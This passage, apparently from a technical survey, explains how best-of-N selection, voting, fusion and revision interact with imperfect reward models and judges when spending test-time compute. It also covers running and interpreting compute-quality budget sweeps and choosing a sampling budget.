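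Choosing the best sample depends on how well the scorer correlates with quality among answers to the same prompt. The correlation over a whole benchmark can be much higher, because some prompts are easy for every model and others are hard, and a scorer's correlation rises if it picks up this difference. In Ma and colleagues' data, even ROUGE-L and BLEU, which both measure word overlap, agreed more on which prompts had high scores (correlation 0.48–0.78) than on which answer to a prompt was best (0.36–0.59).

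The selector's score for the winner also exaggerates its quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work this out for a score equal to true quality plus independent normal noise. On average, the part of the winner's lead over the average score that reflects real quality is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise),

which equals ρ². At ρ = 0.3, only 9% of the lead is real.

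Under these assumptions, more samples never lower the expected quality of the returned answer. But when Gao and colleagues tested real reward models, quality rose and then fell as the number of samples increased.

### When more samples make the answer worse

Quality can fall if the judge makes rare but serious mistakes. Suppose 1% of a model's legal memos cite an invented court decision that fits the client's case perfectly. The judge can't look up the decision and gives these memos its highest scores, although their true quality is two standard deviations below that of an ordinary memo. The judge is fairly good at scoring the other memos, with ρ = 0.6.

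| Samples | Chance that the pool contains an invented decision | Expected quality of the returned memo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | −0.02 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.51 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.61 |
| 64 | 47% | −0.21 |

The memo the judge picks from 64 is worse on average than a single memo drawn at random, even though the judge scores 99% of memos sensibly. A validation sample of 200 random memos would contain about two that the judge misscores, so the judge could look reliable. An evaluator should therefore have experts label the answers the selector picks at each value of N being considered.

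Gao and colleagues were the first to measure this decline carefully. Collecting enough human preferences would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true scores. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, used these to pick the best of N answers, and checked the picks with the large model.

They plotted the results against a measure of how far best-of-N shifts the distribution of answers away from the model's usual ones, the KL divergence:

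KL = log N − (N − 1) / N.

With d as the square root of this number, the true gain followed

gain = d × (α − β × d),

where α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α / 2β and then falls. The researchers chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

The decline is gradual because d grows slowly with N. If the curve peaks at 64 samples, then 4 samples give about 70% of the maximum gain, 16 give 94%, and 1,000 give 87%. But Gao's curves are averages over many prompts, so a serious failure on a few of them may not show up.

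Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated that study's design with newer models and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. They varied M, the number of preference comparisons used to train the selector, from 600 to 300,000. The gain at the best N rose in line with √(log M), which increases by a factor of only 1.4 over that range. In their theory, the best N also grows with M, so a sample limit that suits one selector may be wrong for its replacement.

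Aouad and colleagues conclude that this kind of selection closely resembles picking among normal draws using noisy comparisons, which supports the normal model as a first approximation. But in both studies the "true" scores came from a larger reward model, so a flaw it shares with the smaller ones would not show up as a decline in those scores.

### Wrong answers that pass the check

A selector can accept or reject each answer instead of ranking them. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied systems that keep sampling programs until one passes a set of tests. They used the small test sets from two programming benchmarks as the selector and a much larger set as the grader.

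Drawing more samples raises the chance that at least one program passes the tests, but not the chance that a passing program is right. Accuracy on a given problem therefore can't exceed the share of passing programs that are right, however large the budget. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time and the tests wrongly pass 10% of its failures, this share is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.07) = 81%. If the model solves the problem only 5% of the time, the share falls to 34%.

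Weaker models had more false positives (wrong programs that passed the short tests). Some of these models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited sampling. In mathematics, *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found a gap between automatic and manual marking at every number of samples it tested, so extra sampling did not remove the false positives.

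Stroebl and colleagues then assigned a penalty to wrong programs that pass, since someone might deploy them. The best number of samples was often below 10, even with no penalty for computation. For a weak model, it could be zero if the penalty for a wrong answer exceeded the benefit of a right one.

A simple example shows why the best number of samples is finite. Suppose a model's samples are correct 60% of the time on half of the problems and 2% of the time on the other half, and 10% of wrong programs pass the tests. Returning a correct program scores 1, returning a wrong one that passes scores −1, and returning nothing scores 0.

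| Maximum attempts | Average value per problem |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.20 |
| No limit | 0.11 |

The system finds a passing program for most of the easy problems within three attempts. After that, it is mostly sampling hard problems, where five out of six passing programs are wrong. The same could happen with legal memos if a system keeps sampling until a judge rates one ready to send. Letting the system give up and refer the request to a lawyer may be safer than raising the limit on attempts.

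### A more cautious selector

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-N has a more basic weakness. Let ε be the selector's typical error on the model's answers (the root mean square). Let C measure how rare the answers one would like to return are among the model's samples, with a larger C meaning rarer. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-N falls short of the ideal by at most about

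C / N + ε × √N.

As N grows, the pool becomes more likely to contain a good answer, which the shrinking C / N term reflects, but also more likely to contain a badly overrated one, which the growing ε × √N term reflects. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the sum is 0.31 at 40 samples, 0.19 at 160 and 0.33 at 1,000. These numbers illustrate the shape of the trade-off and are not predictions of actual losses.

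Even with the best N, the loss can be on the order of ε^(2/3), while a better method could reduce it to the order of ε. For ε = 0.001, that is about 0.01 instead of 0.001. This is a worst-case result, and best-of-N does nearly as well as possible when no good answer is extremely rare.

Huang and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, avoids always picking the top score. It works as follows:

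1. Draw N answers and score them.
2. Choose a cutoff λ and give each answer the weight (score − λ) / β, or zero if its score is below the cutoff. Set λ so that the weights average 1. The evaluator chooses β, which controls how cautious the method is.
3. Go through the answers in turn and accept each with a probability proportional to its weight. Return the first one accepted.

Suppose four answers score 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. With β = 0.05, the cutoff is 0.75 and the top two answers have weights of 3 and 1, so the odds are three to one in favour of the top answer. With β = 0.2, the cutoff falls to 0.47 and the odds between the top two are only 1.3 to one.

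This helps because the weight limits how far the method can raise an answer's probability above its usual rate. If the largest possible weight is 5, the method returns memos with invented decisions at most about 5% of the time, however many samples it draws. Best-of-N would return such a memo almost every time if the pool were large enough.

In tests on school mathematics with a small model, Phi-3-Mini, and the weakest of four reward models, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6%. The cautious method left it roughly unchanged (+0.9%). With the strongest reward model, best-of-N did about as well as the cautious method, with gains of 13.1% and 12.4%. Many of the other differences weren't statistically significant. The researchers reported the cautious method at its best β, which a user would have to find by checking answers. The main tests all had answer keys, so they provide little evidence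 of how much the method would help with memos or essays.

### Selecting open-ended answers

Two studies from September 2026 tested best-of-N on text without a single right answer, and they reached very different results.

Zhang and colleagues tested selection by a judge on 400 questions in medicine and science. Two small models, with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, wrote up to 40 answers to each question, and one of two larger judges picked an answer. A third judge, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the picks. The picked answers scored higher than a single answer in all 32 combinations of model, judge, subject and number of answers. The average gain rose from 7.8 points with 4 answers to 17.2 points with 40.

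The gain grew by a factor of 2.2, close to the 2.1 that the normal model predicts, with no sign of a decline up to 40 samples.

In the personalised-writing study described earlier, Ma and colleagues tested four general reward models, measuring headroom by word overlap with the user's own text. With 64 samples, even the best of the four never captured more than 23% of the headroom, and on all but one of the nine datasets it captured less than 12%. On long answers to questions, it never did better than a single sample. In the normal model, capturing 12% of the headroom corresponds to ρ = 0.12.

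Part of the explanation may be that Zhang and colleagues' judges saw the full rubric that the grader later used, so they only had to find the answer that best met it. A system answering a new request has no expert rubric. It could write its own, but machine-written rubrics agree only moderately with expert ones on which answer is best, as the section on rubrics described.

The reward models in the personalised-writing study also had relevant information, since their input included examples or a summary of the user's past texts. But they had been trained to identify generally good answers, and most candidates were already fluent and on topic. The small models in the medical and scientific study probably made more errors that a larger judge could detect.

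The graders also differ. GPT-OSS-120B may favor the same answers as the judges that selected them, especially GPT-OSS-20B, which would inflate the gains. Word overlap can instead exaggerate the headroom, because some of the 64 candidates will match the user's wording by luck, and no selector could predict which. ROUGE-L and BLEU ranked the same candidate first in only 12–37% of pools.

But luck can't account for all of the headroom. Ma and colleagues trained a small scorer on each dataset to predict overlap with the user's text. It beat all four general reward models on every dataset, including when BLEU was the grader. A reward model with 8 billion parameters did better still after the same kind of training. The general models were a poor match for the target, and training a scorer for that target recovered some of the headroom they missed.

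The studies are therefore consistent with each other. They suggest that extra samples are worthwhile when the selector has access to the standard, either through a rubric or through training. A direct test would be to repeat the medical and scientific experiment without showing the judges the rubric.

Selection can also use up much of the budget. Ma and colleagues found that scoring a pool of samples with an 8-billion-parameter reward model took about as much compute as generating it.

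### Choosing by agreement

A system can also choose without a scorer by looking for agreement among its samples. In self-consistency, the usual method for questions with short answers, the model writes several independent solutions, and the system extracts the final answer from each and returns the most common one.

Voting works if the right answer is the most common one, even if the model usually gets the question wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and spreads its errors over many different answers. With enough samples, the right answer wins the vote. But if 40% of the model's answers are the same wrong answer, that answer wins, and more samples make that error more likely. In the log that Bay and Yearick analysed, the model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, but the right answer was its most common answer on 45%.

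Voting accuracy in that log had largely levelled off by about 64 samples. Bay and Yearick suggest sampling until the leading answer stabilises, and estimate the number of samples needed from the effective number of different answers,

1 / Σ p²,

where p is the probability of each answer. Four equally likely answers give an effective number of four. This is only a rough guide. If two answers have probabilities of 40% and 35%, it can take hundreds of samples to tell reliably which is more common.

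Voting can be hard to beat when there are only a few possible answers. *Evaluating the Role of Verifiers in Test-Time Scaling for Legal Reasoning Tasks* (Romano, Schwarz and Giofrè, 2025) compared voting with best-of-16 on five sets of legal questions. When a 70-billion-parameter model wrote the answers and a law-trained scorer of the same size chose among them, best-of-16 scored between 2.1% lower and 0.6% higher than voting on four of the sets. It scored 10.2% higher on the fifth, where each question had 32 options for votes to scatter across. Romano and colleagues did not test written answers, where exact voting is impossible because almost every sample is different.

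Universal self-consistency adapts voting to free text. It puts all the samples into one prompt and asks a language model to pick the one that agrees best with the rest. This takes only one extra call, but the model has to read all the samples at once, and their order may affect its choice.

ModeX instead measures how similar the answers are. It links similar answers in a network, repeatedly splits the network into clusters to find the main group, and returns an answer from the centre of that group. A simpler version picks the answer with the highest average similarity to the others. Suppose three of four replies to a job-offer question recommend asking for more time, and the fourth recommends accepting at once. The method returns one of the three because they are similar to one another.

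These methods avoid the biases of a judge model's scores, but they assume that a typical answer is a good one. That is reasonable when mistakes are scattered, as with an invented court decision that appears in one memo out of 20, but not when originality matters. If four out of five metaphors about time mention a river, these methods will choose a river metaphor. They could also discard a memo for containing a sound argument that the other memos missed. Drawing more samples then gives a better estimate of the model's usual answer without improving on it.

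### Combining and revising answers

No selector can return anything better than the best answer in the pool. Fusion avoids this limit by having a model write a new answer from several samples. The system gives the model the original request and the samples in one prompt, and asks it to keep the best material and resolve any contradictions.

Suppose a good memo has to make five points, and each sampled memo makes each point with probability 0.6, independently. On average, a single memo covers three points. With three samples, a perfect selector would return a memo that covers 3.9 points on average, but the three memos together cover 4.7. Fusion could therefore do better than perfect selection if the model kept every correct point.

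However, the model still has to identify what is correct. If each memo also contains a different false claim, a model that merges them without checking will include all three false claims. Fusion may also produce a longer answer, which some graders would reward for its length alone. It works better for reports and legal memos, where good points from different drafts can be combined, than for poems, where the best lines of three drafts may not fit together.

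Revision starts from one answer instead of several. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the judge reads the question, the answer and the rubric, then chooses one to three general instructions from a list of eight, such as "check factual claims" or "cover all parts". In a separate call without the rubric, the judge turns these instructions into specific feedback. The model then rewrites its answer once, and the system returns the new version.

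The average score rose by 1.1 to 22.8 points in all eight combinations of model, judge and subject. Hiding the rubric from the second call stopped the judge from copying criteria into the feedback, but the rubric had still guided the choice of instructions. The judges were also larger than the models they advised, so some of the improvement may have come from the judges' knowledge, and a model that criticises its own work might gain less.

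Using the judge earlier, to choose among partial answers, had mixed results. Zhang and colleagues had the judge score each answer line by line, and continued only the most promising ones. With the largest budget, this raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score in medicine from 52.2 to as much as 66.0. In science, the same model scored at most 54.8, slightly below the 55.1 it got by writing one answer.

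Returning every revision also risks replacing a good answer with a worse one. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (Tomihari and Ichikawa, 2026) reduces this risk by keeping the original winner as a candidate. The method scores a small pool of answers against a list of criteria. If no answer scores well, or if too many criteria remain uncertain, it uses the judge's comments to write three more answers: a repair of the winner, a repair of the runner-up, and a new answer that takes a different approach. The judge then chooses among the original winner and any new answers that pass basic checks.

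They compared this with selection from the original pool, using two models on eight programming and reasoning benchmarks. Accuracy rose in nine of the 16 comparisons, stayed the same in four and fell in three. The largest gain was four percentage points. The method solved some programming problems for which every answer in the original pool was wrong, which selection alone cannot do. But it used more computation, so the results don't show whether a larger initial pool with the same total computation would have worked as well.

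## Measuring how quality changes with compute

A budget sweep runs the same system at several test-time budgets and grades the answers at each one. Plotting the average grade against the budget gives a compute-quality curve, whose slope shows how much each increase in the budget improves the answers. Without an answer key, the curve can rise when the answers haven't improved, or stay flat when they have.

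### Running a budget sweep

The evaluator starts by fixing the model, the prompts and every other setting that affects the answers. Hariri and colleagues count among these settings the prompt template, the sampling settings, the selector, the stopping rule, and what the system returns if no candidate is usable. The prompts should resemble real requests and leave room for improvement. If one sample already answers them all well, or if no number of samples would produce good answers, the curve of quality against compute will be flat.

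The way the evaluator varies the budget can also distort the curve. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, studied a method that lowers the budget by enforcing a maximum length and raises it by adding the word "Wait" when the model is about to stop. Most of the apparent benefit of compute came from the maximum length cutting answers short at low budgets. Such a curve shows how much a model loses when interrupted, which may differ greatly from what it would gain by continuing past its usual stopping point. Evaluators should therefore report how many answers hit the limit at each budget, even when the limit is high. In Hariri and colleagues' tests, 16% of one model's answers at high reasoning effort reached a limit of 81,920 tokens, while none did at low effort.

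Budgets should match on total cost:

total cost = generation + scoring + control + final decision.

The cost of an answer includes discarded samples and every call to the selector. Suppose each sample costs 2 cents and the selector is a judge that costs 1 cent per call. Scoring 8 samples once each and returning the best costs 24 cents, enough for 12 samples under a voting method without a judge. If the judge instead compares every pair of the 8 samples in both orders, the total is 72 cents, enough for 36 samples. Calls to the grader that measures the quality of the final answers don't count, because the system doesn't use them to answer requests.

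Tokens are a more stable unit than money for comparing methods. *ATEST* (2026) found that the cost of one sample on a shared GPU varied by a factor of up to 4.1 depending on the load. Evaluators should report waiting time separately, because 16 samples drawn in parallel may take little longer than one, while 16 rounds of revision must run one after another.

An evaluator can generate fewer answers by drawing the largest pool once and using subsets of it for the smaller budgets. Hariri and colleagues average over many random subsets of each size, which also lets them compare selectors on the same answers. For one model, they drew 80 answers to each of 120 competition mathematics problems. The share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 76% with one sample to 92% with 80. Voting reached 78%, while choosing the answer whose tokens had the highest average log probability lowered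 accuracy to 66%. Whether the curve rose or fell therefore depended on the selector. Evaluators can't use a shared pool to measure how much a system would save by stopping early. The curve may also look smoother than one from separate runs, because neighbouring points share many answers.

The grader should be a different model from the selector, preferably using criteria that the selector was not given. The evaluator should also record the average length of the returned answers, or hold it fixed if length should not count as part of the improvement.

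Finally, the evaluator should compare budgets prompt by prompt. Let d be the score at the larger budget minus the score at the smaller one for the same prompt, s the standard deviation of these differences, and n the number of prompts. The 95% interval for the gain is approximately

average of d ± 1.96 × s / √n.

Suppose scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 2 points, but the difference between two budgets on the same prompt has a standard deviation of only 1.1. If both budgets are tested on the same 120 prompts, the margin of error on the average difference is ±0.2 points. Testing each budget on a separate set of 120 prompts would give a margin of ±0.5.

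Many studies calculate the confidence interval by resampling the prompts. Hariri and colleagues warn that this leaves out the variation from drawing new answers or calling the judge again. To capture that variation, a study has to repeat the whole run, including selection and grading, with new random seeds.

### Four ways a curve can mislead

Answers often get longer as the budget grows, and many judges prefer longer answers. Suppose a judge adds 0.2 points for every extra 100 words, and the average answer grows from 400 words at the smallest budget to 700 at the largest. The curve rises by 0.6 points even if the extra words don't improve the answers. One check is to also grade the longest sample in each pool. If it scores as well as the selector's choice, length may explain the gain.

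A curve can also rise because the selector and the grader make the same mistakes. Suppose the selector's score is the sum of true quality, an error it shares with the grader, and an error of its own, all independent and with a variance of 1. With 16 samples, best-of-N raises true quality by 1.02 standard deviations under the normal model from the previous section. The grader reports a gain of 2.04, because the selector has also favoured answers that the grader overrates. In general, the reported gain is too large by a factor of

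1 + variance of the shared error / variance of true quality.

This factor is the same at every N, so the curve has the same shape as a real improvement. Even if all the samples were equally good, the reported quality would rise with N. Using a different model as the grader helps only as far as its errors differ from the selector's.

The model that writes the answers may also be a poor choice for selecting among them. In Hariri and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.6 scored answers to mathematics problems without seeing the answer key. A right answer outscored a wrong one 88% of the time when other models had written them, but 74% of the time when Qwen3.6 had written them itself. Qwen3.6 may repeat its own mistakes when checking, or its wrong answers may be harder to spot.

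Near the top of the scale, scores can level off while quality keeps rising. Suppose answers at four successive budgets have an average quality of 7, 8, 9 and 10, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the judge gives 10 to anything that deserves 10 or more. The average score rises by 0.95, then 0.84, then 0.63. This looks like diminishing returns, although each increase in the budget raised average quality by one point. Harder prompts and the remedies for lenient judges described earlier can reveal these gains.

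An average can also hide opposite trends. If 60% of prompts are research questions whose answers improve by 0.5 points, and 40% are requests for short advice whose answers get worse by 0.6, the average rises by only 0.06. The best policy would be a large budget for the research questions and a small one for the advice requests. In Ma and colleagues' personalised-writing study, the best general reward model captured about 5% of the headroom on average, but its picks scored slightly below a single sample on two of the nine datasets. Evaluators should choose the groups before looking at the results, because with enough groups, some will show opposite trends by chance.

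### Voting with small models

In *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, Ahmed and Elafifi (2026) varied the number of samples from 1 to 64 for three instruction-tuned models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, and repeated the run with a second random seed. Each model answered the same 250 prompts: 120 open-ended requests such as brainstorming and creative writing, 80 questions with a reference answer in prose, and 50 mathematics problems.

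The system grouped each pool of open-ended answers by meaning and returned the most central answer in the largest group. For mathematics, it returned the most common final answer in the largest group. GPT-4o-mini then graded the returned text from 1 to 10. The selection step used no judge, which largely rules out errors shared between the selector and the grader.

The table shows the gain over a single sample for the main model, Qwen2.5-3B, with 95% paired intervals. The mathematics results come from a larger run on 200 problems, which stopped at 32 samples.

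| Samples | Mathematics, percentage points | Open-ended text, judge points |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | +4.0 (1.0 to 7.5) | +0.03 (−0.14 to 0.19) |
| 8 | +7.0 (3.0 to 11.5) | +0.13 (−0.03 to 0.31) |
| 16 | +8.0 (3.5 to 12.5) | +0.12 (−0.07 to 0.31) |
| 32 | +8.5 (4.0 to 13.0) | +0.15 (−0.03 to 0.35) |
| 64 | Not run | +0.24 (0.05 to 0.44) |

Voting raised accuracy on mathematics from 59% to 67.5%. On open-ended text, its gain was distinguishable from zero only with 64 samples, and on the prose questions it was not distinguishable from zero at any sample count. Universal self-consistency, in which the model itself picks the most typical answer, gained 0.33 points on open-ended text with 8 samples but nothing with 64.

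The other two models showed a similar pattern. Averaged over both seeds, voting gained 10 to 29 percentage points on the 50 mathematics problems, depending on the model, and at most 0.30 judge points on open-ended text. These figures use the best score from the six budgets, one of which is a single sample, so they can't be negative and probably overstate the gain from any budget chosen in advance.

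A gain of 8.5 percentage points is not necessarily larger than a gain of 0.24 judge points, because the units differ. Dividing each gain by the standard deviation of single-sample scores across prompts gives a rough comparison. That standard deviation is 49 percentage points for mathematics and about 2 judge points for open-ended text, judging by the interval that Ahmed and Elafifi report for 40 prompts. The gains are then 0.17 and 0.12 standard deviations, which are much closer than the raw numbers. The contrast with open-ended text is clearer for Llama-3.2-3B, whose accuracy rose from 23% to 52%, a gain of about 0.7 standard deviations.

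### Why voting gained so little

Ahmed and Elafifi's explanation is that the open-ended samples hardly differed in meaning. For the median prompt, 97% of Qwen's answers fell into one group, which left almost nothing to decide by voting. All 64 answers to "Should I buy a horse?" opened the same way and differed only in the factors they listed.

They attribute this collapse to instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, rather than to the model's size. Before instruction tuning, only 38% of the same model's answers fell in the largest group. For a larger instruction-tuned model, with 7 billion parameters, all the answers fell in one group on the median prompt, though this check covered only 20 prompts. But the difference was much smaller on a separate set of 40 prompts, where the largest group held 75% of the answers before instruction tuning and 100% after it.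 Instruction tuning also made the answers much better, so the comparison can't separate its effect on variety from its effect on quality.

Similarity in meaning also does not show that the answers were equally good. Ahmed and Elafifi note that their method can count answers as the same if they share a template but differ in substance. For example, one answer about buying a horse might mention vet bills and another might not. Voting by meaning ignores that difference, but a good selector might account for it. The study graded only the answers that the selection methods returned, so it did not measure headroom. Its nearly flat curve shows that voting gained little, but the pools may still have contained better answers.

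Ahmed and Elafifi also tried to increase variety by raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random. Raising it from 1.0 to 1.5 lowered the quality of a single answer by 0.81 points. Voting over the more varied answers recovered only 0.17 points (−0.11 to 0.42), leaving the result 0.64 points below a single answer at a temperature of 1.0. The higher-temperature runs also used a looser limit on unlikely words, so temperature alone may not explain the whole loss. The researchers did not test other ways to increase variety, such as rewording the prompt for each sample.

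The variety that temperature adds can be more useful on reasoning problems. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* found that different temperatures solve different subsets of problems. Sampling at several temperatures can therefore produce correct answers that a single temperature would miss, and a checker can find them.

The judge's scores in the small-model study agreed fairly well with human ratings. Ahmed and Elafifi scored 100 open-ended answers without seeing the judge's scores. Their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the judge's, compared with 0.73 between the two researchers, but the judge's scores were about 1.6 points higher. Scores from a second judge, Llama-3.1-8B, had a correlation of 0.60 with the first judge's over 480 answers. Returning the longest sample scored no better than returning the first, so a preference for length is unlikely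 to explain the small gain from voting.

But the 100 answers covered the whole range of scores, while the answers in the sweep mostly fell within a narrow band. Telling a 3 from an 8 is much easier than telling an 8 from an 8.3, so a correlation of 0.79 is weak evidence that the judge can detect small improvements. The results also come from very small models and one source of open-ended prompts, and may not hold for the models people now use for professional work.

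### Fusion and selection on professional tasks

Chen and colleagues report results on specialised, open-ended tasks, drawing on a companion paper, *Test-Time Scaling in the Wild* (Romano, Raj and colleagues, August 2026). The researchers compared best-of-N, several kinds of search, revision and fusion at equal token budgets. They separated exploration, which produces a pool of candidates, from exploitation, which turns that pool into one answer.

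Exploration steadily improved the best candidate in the pool as the budget grew, but exploitation was the bottleneck, as in Ma and colleagues' study. The reward models' scores correlated only weakly with true quality, so their choices were close to random at any budget. Guiding the search with reward models made the results worse because it reduced the variety of candidates. Selection by reward model recovered about 15% of the headroom, while fusion recovered about 40%. In the normal model, a selector's scores would need a correlation of 0.4 with true quality to match fusion.

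Part of the rise in the best candidate's grade could be grading noise. If 16 answers are equally good and the grader's noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest grade will be about 0.9 points above the average. But this noise inflates the headroom for every method, so it can't explain why fusion recovered more of the headroom than selection did.

Chen and colleagues then used fusion with their own model, Thomson-1.0-Large. At N = 4, the model writes three candidates and combines them in a fourth call.

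| Benchmark | Single answer | Fusion, N = 4 | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax questions | 44.0% | 52.8% | 8.8 |
| Legal research | 73.4% | 78.6% | 5.2 |
| Financial analysis | 39.0% | 42.1% | 3.1 |
| Final review of contracts | 56.3% | 58.7% | 2.4 |
| Academic legal benchmarks | 68.4% | 70.7% | 2.3 |
| Varied legal queries | 89.2% | 91.1% | 1.9 |
| Long documents | 73.0% | 74.8% | 1.8 |
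| Factuality | 73.7% | 75.1% | 1.4 |

An outside company, Vals AI, ran the evaluations on the three benchmarks with the largest gains, which makes those results more convincing. The published table gives no confidence intervals, so some of the smaller gains could be noise. Some of the benchmarks have answer keys, including the multiple-choice bar exam in the academic legal group.

When N doubled from 4 to 8, the score stayed flat or fell on four of the five benchmark groups tested across the full range. Chen and colleagues see this as further evidence that exploitation is the bottleneck. If N = 8 means seven candidates and one fusion call, headroom should grow by about 60% under the normal model. A system that recovered 40% of the headroom with three candidates would then recover only 25% with seven if its answers were no better. A better fusion method might therefore make larger pools worthwhile.

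The gain also depended on how well the model had been trained for the task. Chen and colleagues ran the same fusion method on Qwen3.5-397B, the open-weight model they built Thomson from. The table shows averages over four groups of benchmarks.

| Model | Single answer | Fusion, N = 4 | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 65.1% | 71.2% | 6.1 |
| Thomson-1.0-Large | 71.9% | 73.9% | 2.0 |

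A single answer from Thomson scored slightly higher than fusion with the original model and used about a quarter of the inference compute. Fusion and further training seem to correct some of the same mistakes, so evaluators should repeat a sweep after changing the model.

The cheaper option depends on the number of requests. Thomson's final training run cost less than $450,000. If one answer from the original model costs 10 cents, fusion adds about 30 cents per request, which adds up to $450,000 after 1.5 million requests. Total development cost about $40 million, but much of that paid for research and infrastructure that Thomson Reuters can reuse.

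A system can also divide its compute budget across several stages of a long task. *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (2026) tests this with Selective TTS, a method for models that work together to write illustrated reports on a dataset. The method produces alternatives at those stages and has judges discard the weak ones early, instead of repeatedly revising the finished report. At a fixed compute budget, it raised the average score from 61.64 to 65.86 and made the scores less variable.

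The judge used for evaluation agreed with experts at a Kendall's τ of 0.55, which means it ordered about 78% of pairs as the experts did, ignoring ties. If it has the same biases as the judges that discard alternatives, part of the 4.2-point gain may not be real. A fixed-budget comparison also shows only how to divide that budget, not whether a larger one would be worthwhile.

### When the curve is flat

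A flat curve might mean that the pool contains nothing better than an ordinary sample, that the selector misses the better answers, that the grader can't detect the improvement, or that the study is too small.

An evaluator can use the intervals to tell whether a study is too small. On the prose questions in the small-model study, voting with 64 samples gained 0.09 points, with an interval from −0.36 to 0.54. This result is compatible with a gain of half a point, which is more than voting achieved on open-ended text. Before running a sweep, the evaluator should choose the smallest gain that would matter. If the whole interval lies below that value, the measured gain is too small to matter, provided the grader can detect real improvements.

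To test the grader, the evaluator can create two outputs with a known difference in quality. For example, a lawyer takes a memo generated with the smallest budget and corrects a wrong citation or adds a missing deadline, without changing the style or adding much length. If the grader gives both versions the same score, it would probably also miss the same improvement from a larger budget.

The test should include improvements to answers that are already good. Ahmed and Elafifi's judge detected the loss of quality at a high temperature, but a loss of coherence may be easier to detect than a slight improvement in a sound answer.

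Experts can then compare answers from the smallest and largest budgets, without knowing which is which. If they would prefer the larger budget's answer in 60% of pairs, a test with about 200 pairs has an 80% chance of detecting that preference. If they show no preference, the experts can grade every sample in a few of the largest pools to see whether the selector missed better answers.

| Smallest against largest budget | All samples in the pool | Likely cause of the flat curve |
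|---|---|---|
| Experts prefer the largest | Not needed | The grader misses the gain |
| Experts have no clear preference | The best is clearly better than the one returned | The selector misses better answers |
| Experts have no clear preference | All are about equally good | More samples of this kind add little |

These tests could help explain the flat HealthBench curve in the AISI study, where longer runs barely raised the score but choosing the best of ten shorter runs raised it considerably. The judge evidently gave the runs different scores, but choosing the highest of ten also favours runs that the judge overrated by chance. Grading the chosen runs again with new judge calls would show how much of their advantage was noise, and having physicians compare them with ordinary runs would show whether the rest reflected better answers.

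Grading whole pools is the most expensive test, since 20 prompts with 16 samples each require 320 expert grades. But the same grades also show how well the selector's scores track quality among answers to a single prompt, which the evaluator needs to know before spending compute on a larger pool.

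## Setting a budget from an uncertain score

Setting a budget from a compute-quality curve also requires deciding what each improvement is worth, which even a perfect ranking of the answers doesn't determine.

### Why a perfect ranking doesn't fix a budget

Suppose a system draws N samples at $0.01 each and returns the best one. On every prompt, the returned answer scores 7.0 with one sample, 7.4 with two, 7.7 with four, 7.9 with eight and 8.0 with 16. The scores contain no errors, so the answers are ranked correctly.

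The table shows the value of these answers under three assumptions. Each point is worth $0.10 under the first and $0.30 under the second. Under the third, the five scores are worth $0.70, $0.71, $0.73, $0.80 and $0.95, as they might be if improving a draft adds little value until it is nearly ready to send.

| Samples | Score | Cost | Net value at $0.10 a point | Net value at $0.30 a point | Net value on the third scale |
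|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 | $0.01 | $0.69 | $2.09 | $0.69 |
| 2 | 7.4 | $0.02 | $0.72 | $2.20 | $0.69 |
| 4 | 7.7 | $0.04 | **$0.73** | $2.27 | $0.69 |
| 8 | 7.9 | $0.08 | $0.71 | **$2.29** | $0.72 |
| 16 | 8.0 | $0.16 | $0.64 | $2.24 | **$0.79** |

The best N is 4, 8 or 16 depending on the values we assign to the scores, even though the answers are the same. The order of the answers doesn't rule out any of the five budgets, because each one comes out best if we choose values that rise sharply at its score and barely rise anywhere else.

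A rough estimate of what a point is worth rules out most budgets. If every point is worth the same amount, four samples are best when a point is worth between 7 and 20 cents, and eight are best between 20 and 80 cents. A buyer who can only place the value between 25 and 60 cents can choose eight samples without a more exact estimate.

### Plateaus and targets

The simplest rule is to stop when the curve flattens. In the example, an evaluator who stops once the next doubling adds less than 0.25 points would choose four samples. As the first section explained, the cutoff acts as a price per point, and this price rises along the curve when the evaluator measures the gain per doubling. Going from 4 samples to 8 costs 4 cents, so a cutoff of 0.2 points implies a price of 20 cents a point. Going from 64 to 128 costs 64 cents, so the same cutoff implies $3.20 a point.

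A curve doesn't have to flatten for a best budget to exist. METR notes that many studies report roughly log-linear scaling, in which each doubling of compute adds about the same amount to the score. If each doubling adds b points, a point is worth v and a sample costs c, the best number of samples is

N = v × b / (c × ln 2).

With b = 0.3, v = $0.30 and c = $0.01, the best budget is 13 samples. On such a curve, doubling v, the value of a point, doubles the best budget.

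Another rule is to choose the smallest budget that reaches a target win rate against a fixed baseline, such as a professional's work. This avoids having to decide how much a gain in quality is worth, but it assumes that the target is the right one and that exceeding it has no value. It also doesn't yield a budget if none reaches the target.

How ties are counted can determine which budget meets the target. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that the public leaderboard for *GDPval*, the benchmark of professional work, lists both a win rate and a combined rate of wins and ties. Suppose a small budget wins 40% of comparisons and ties 15%, while a large one wins 46% and ties 8%. If the target is 45%, the small budget is enough if ties count as wins, but the large one is needed if only wins count.

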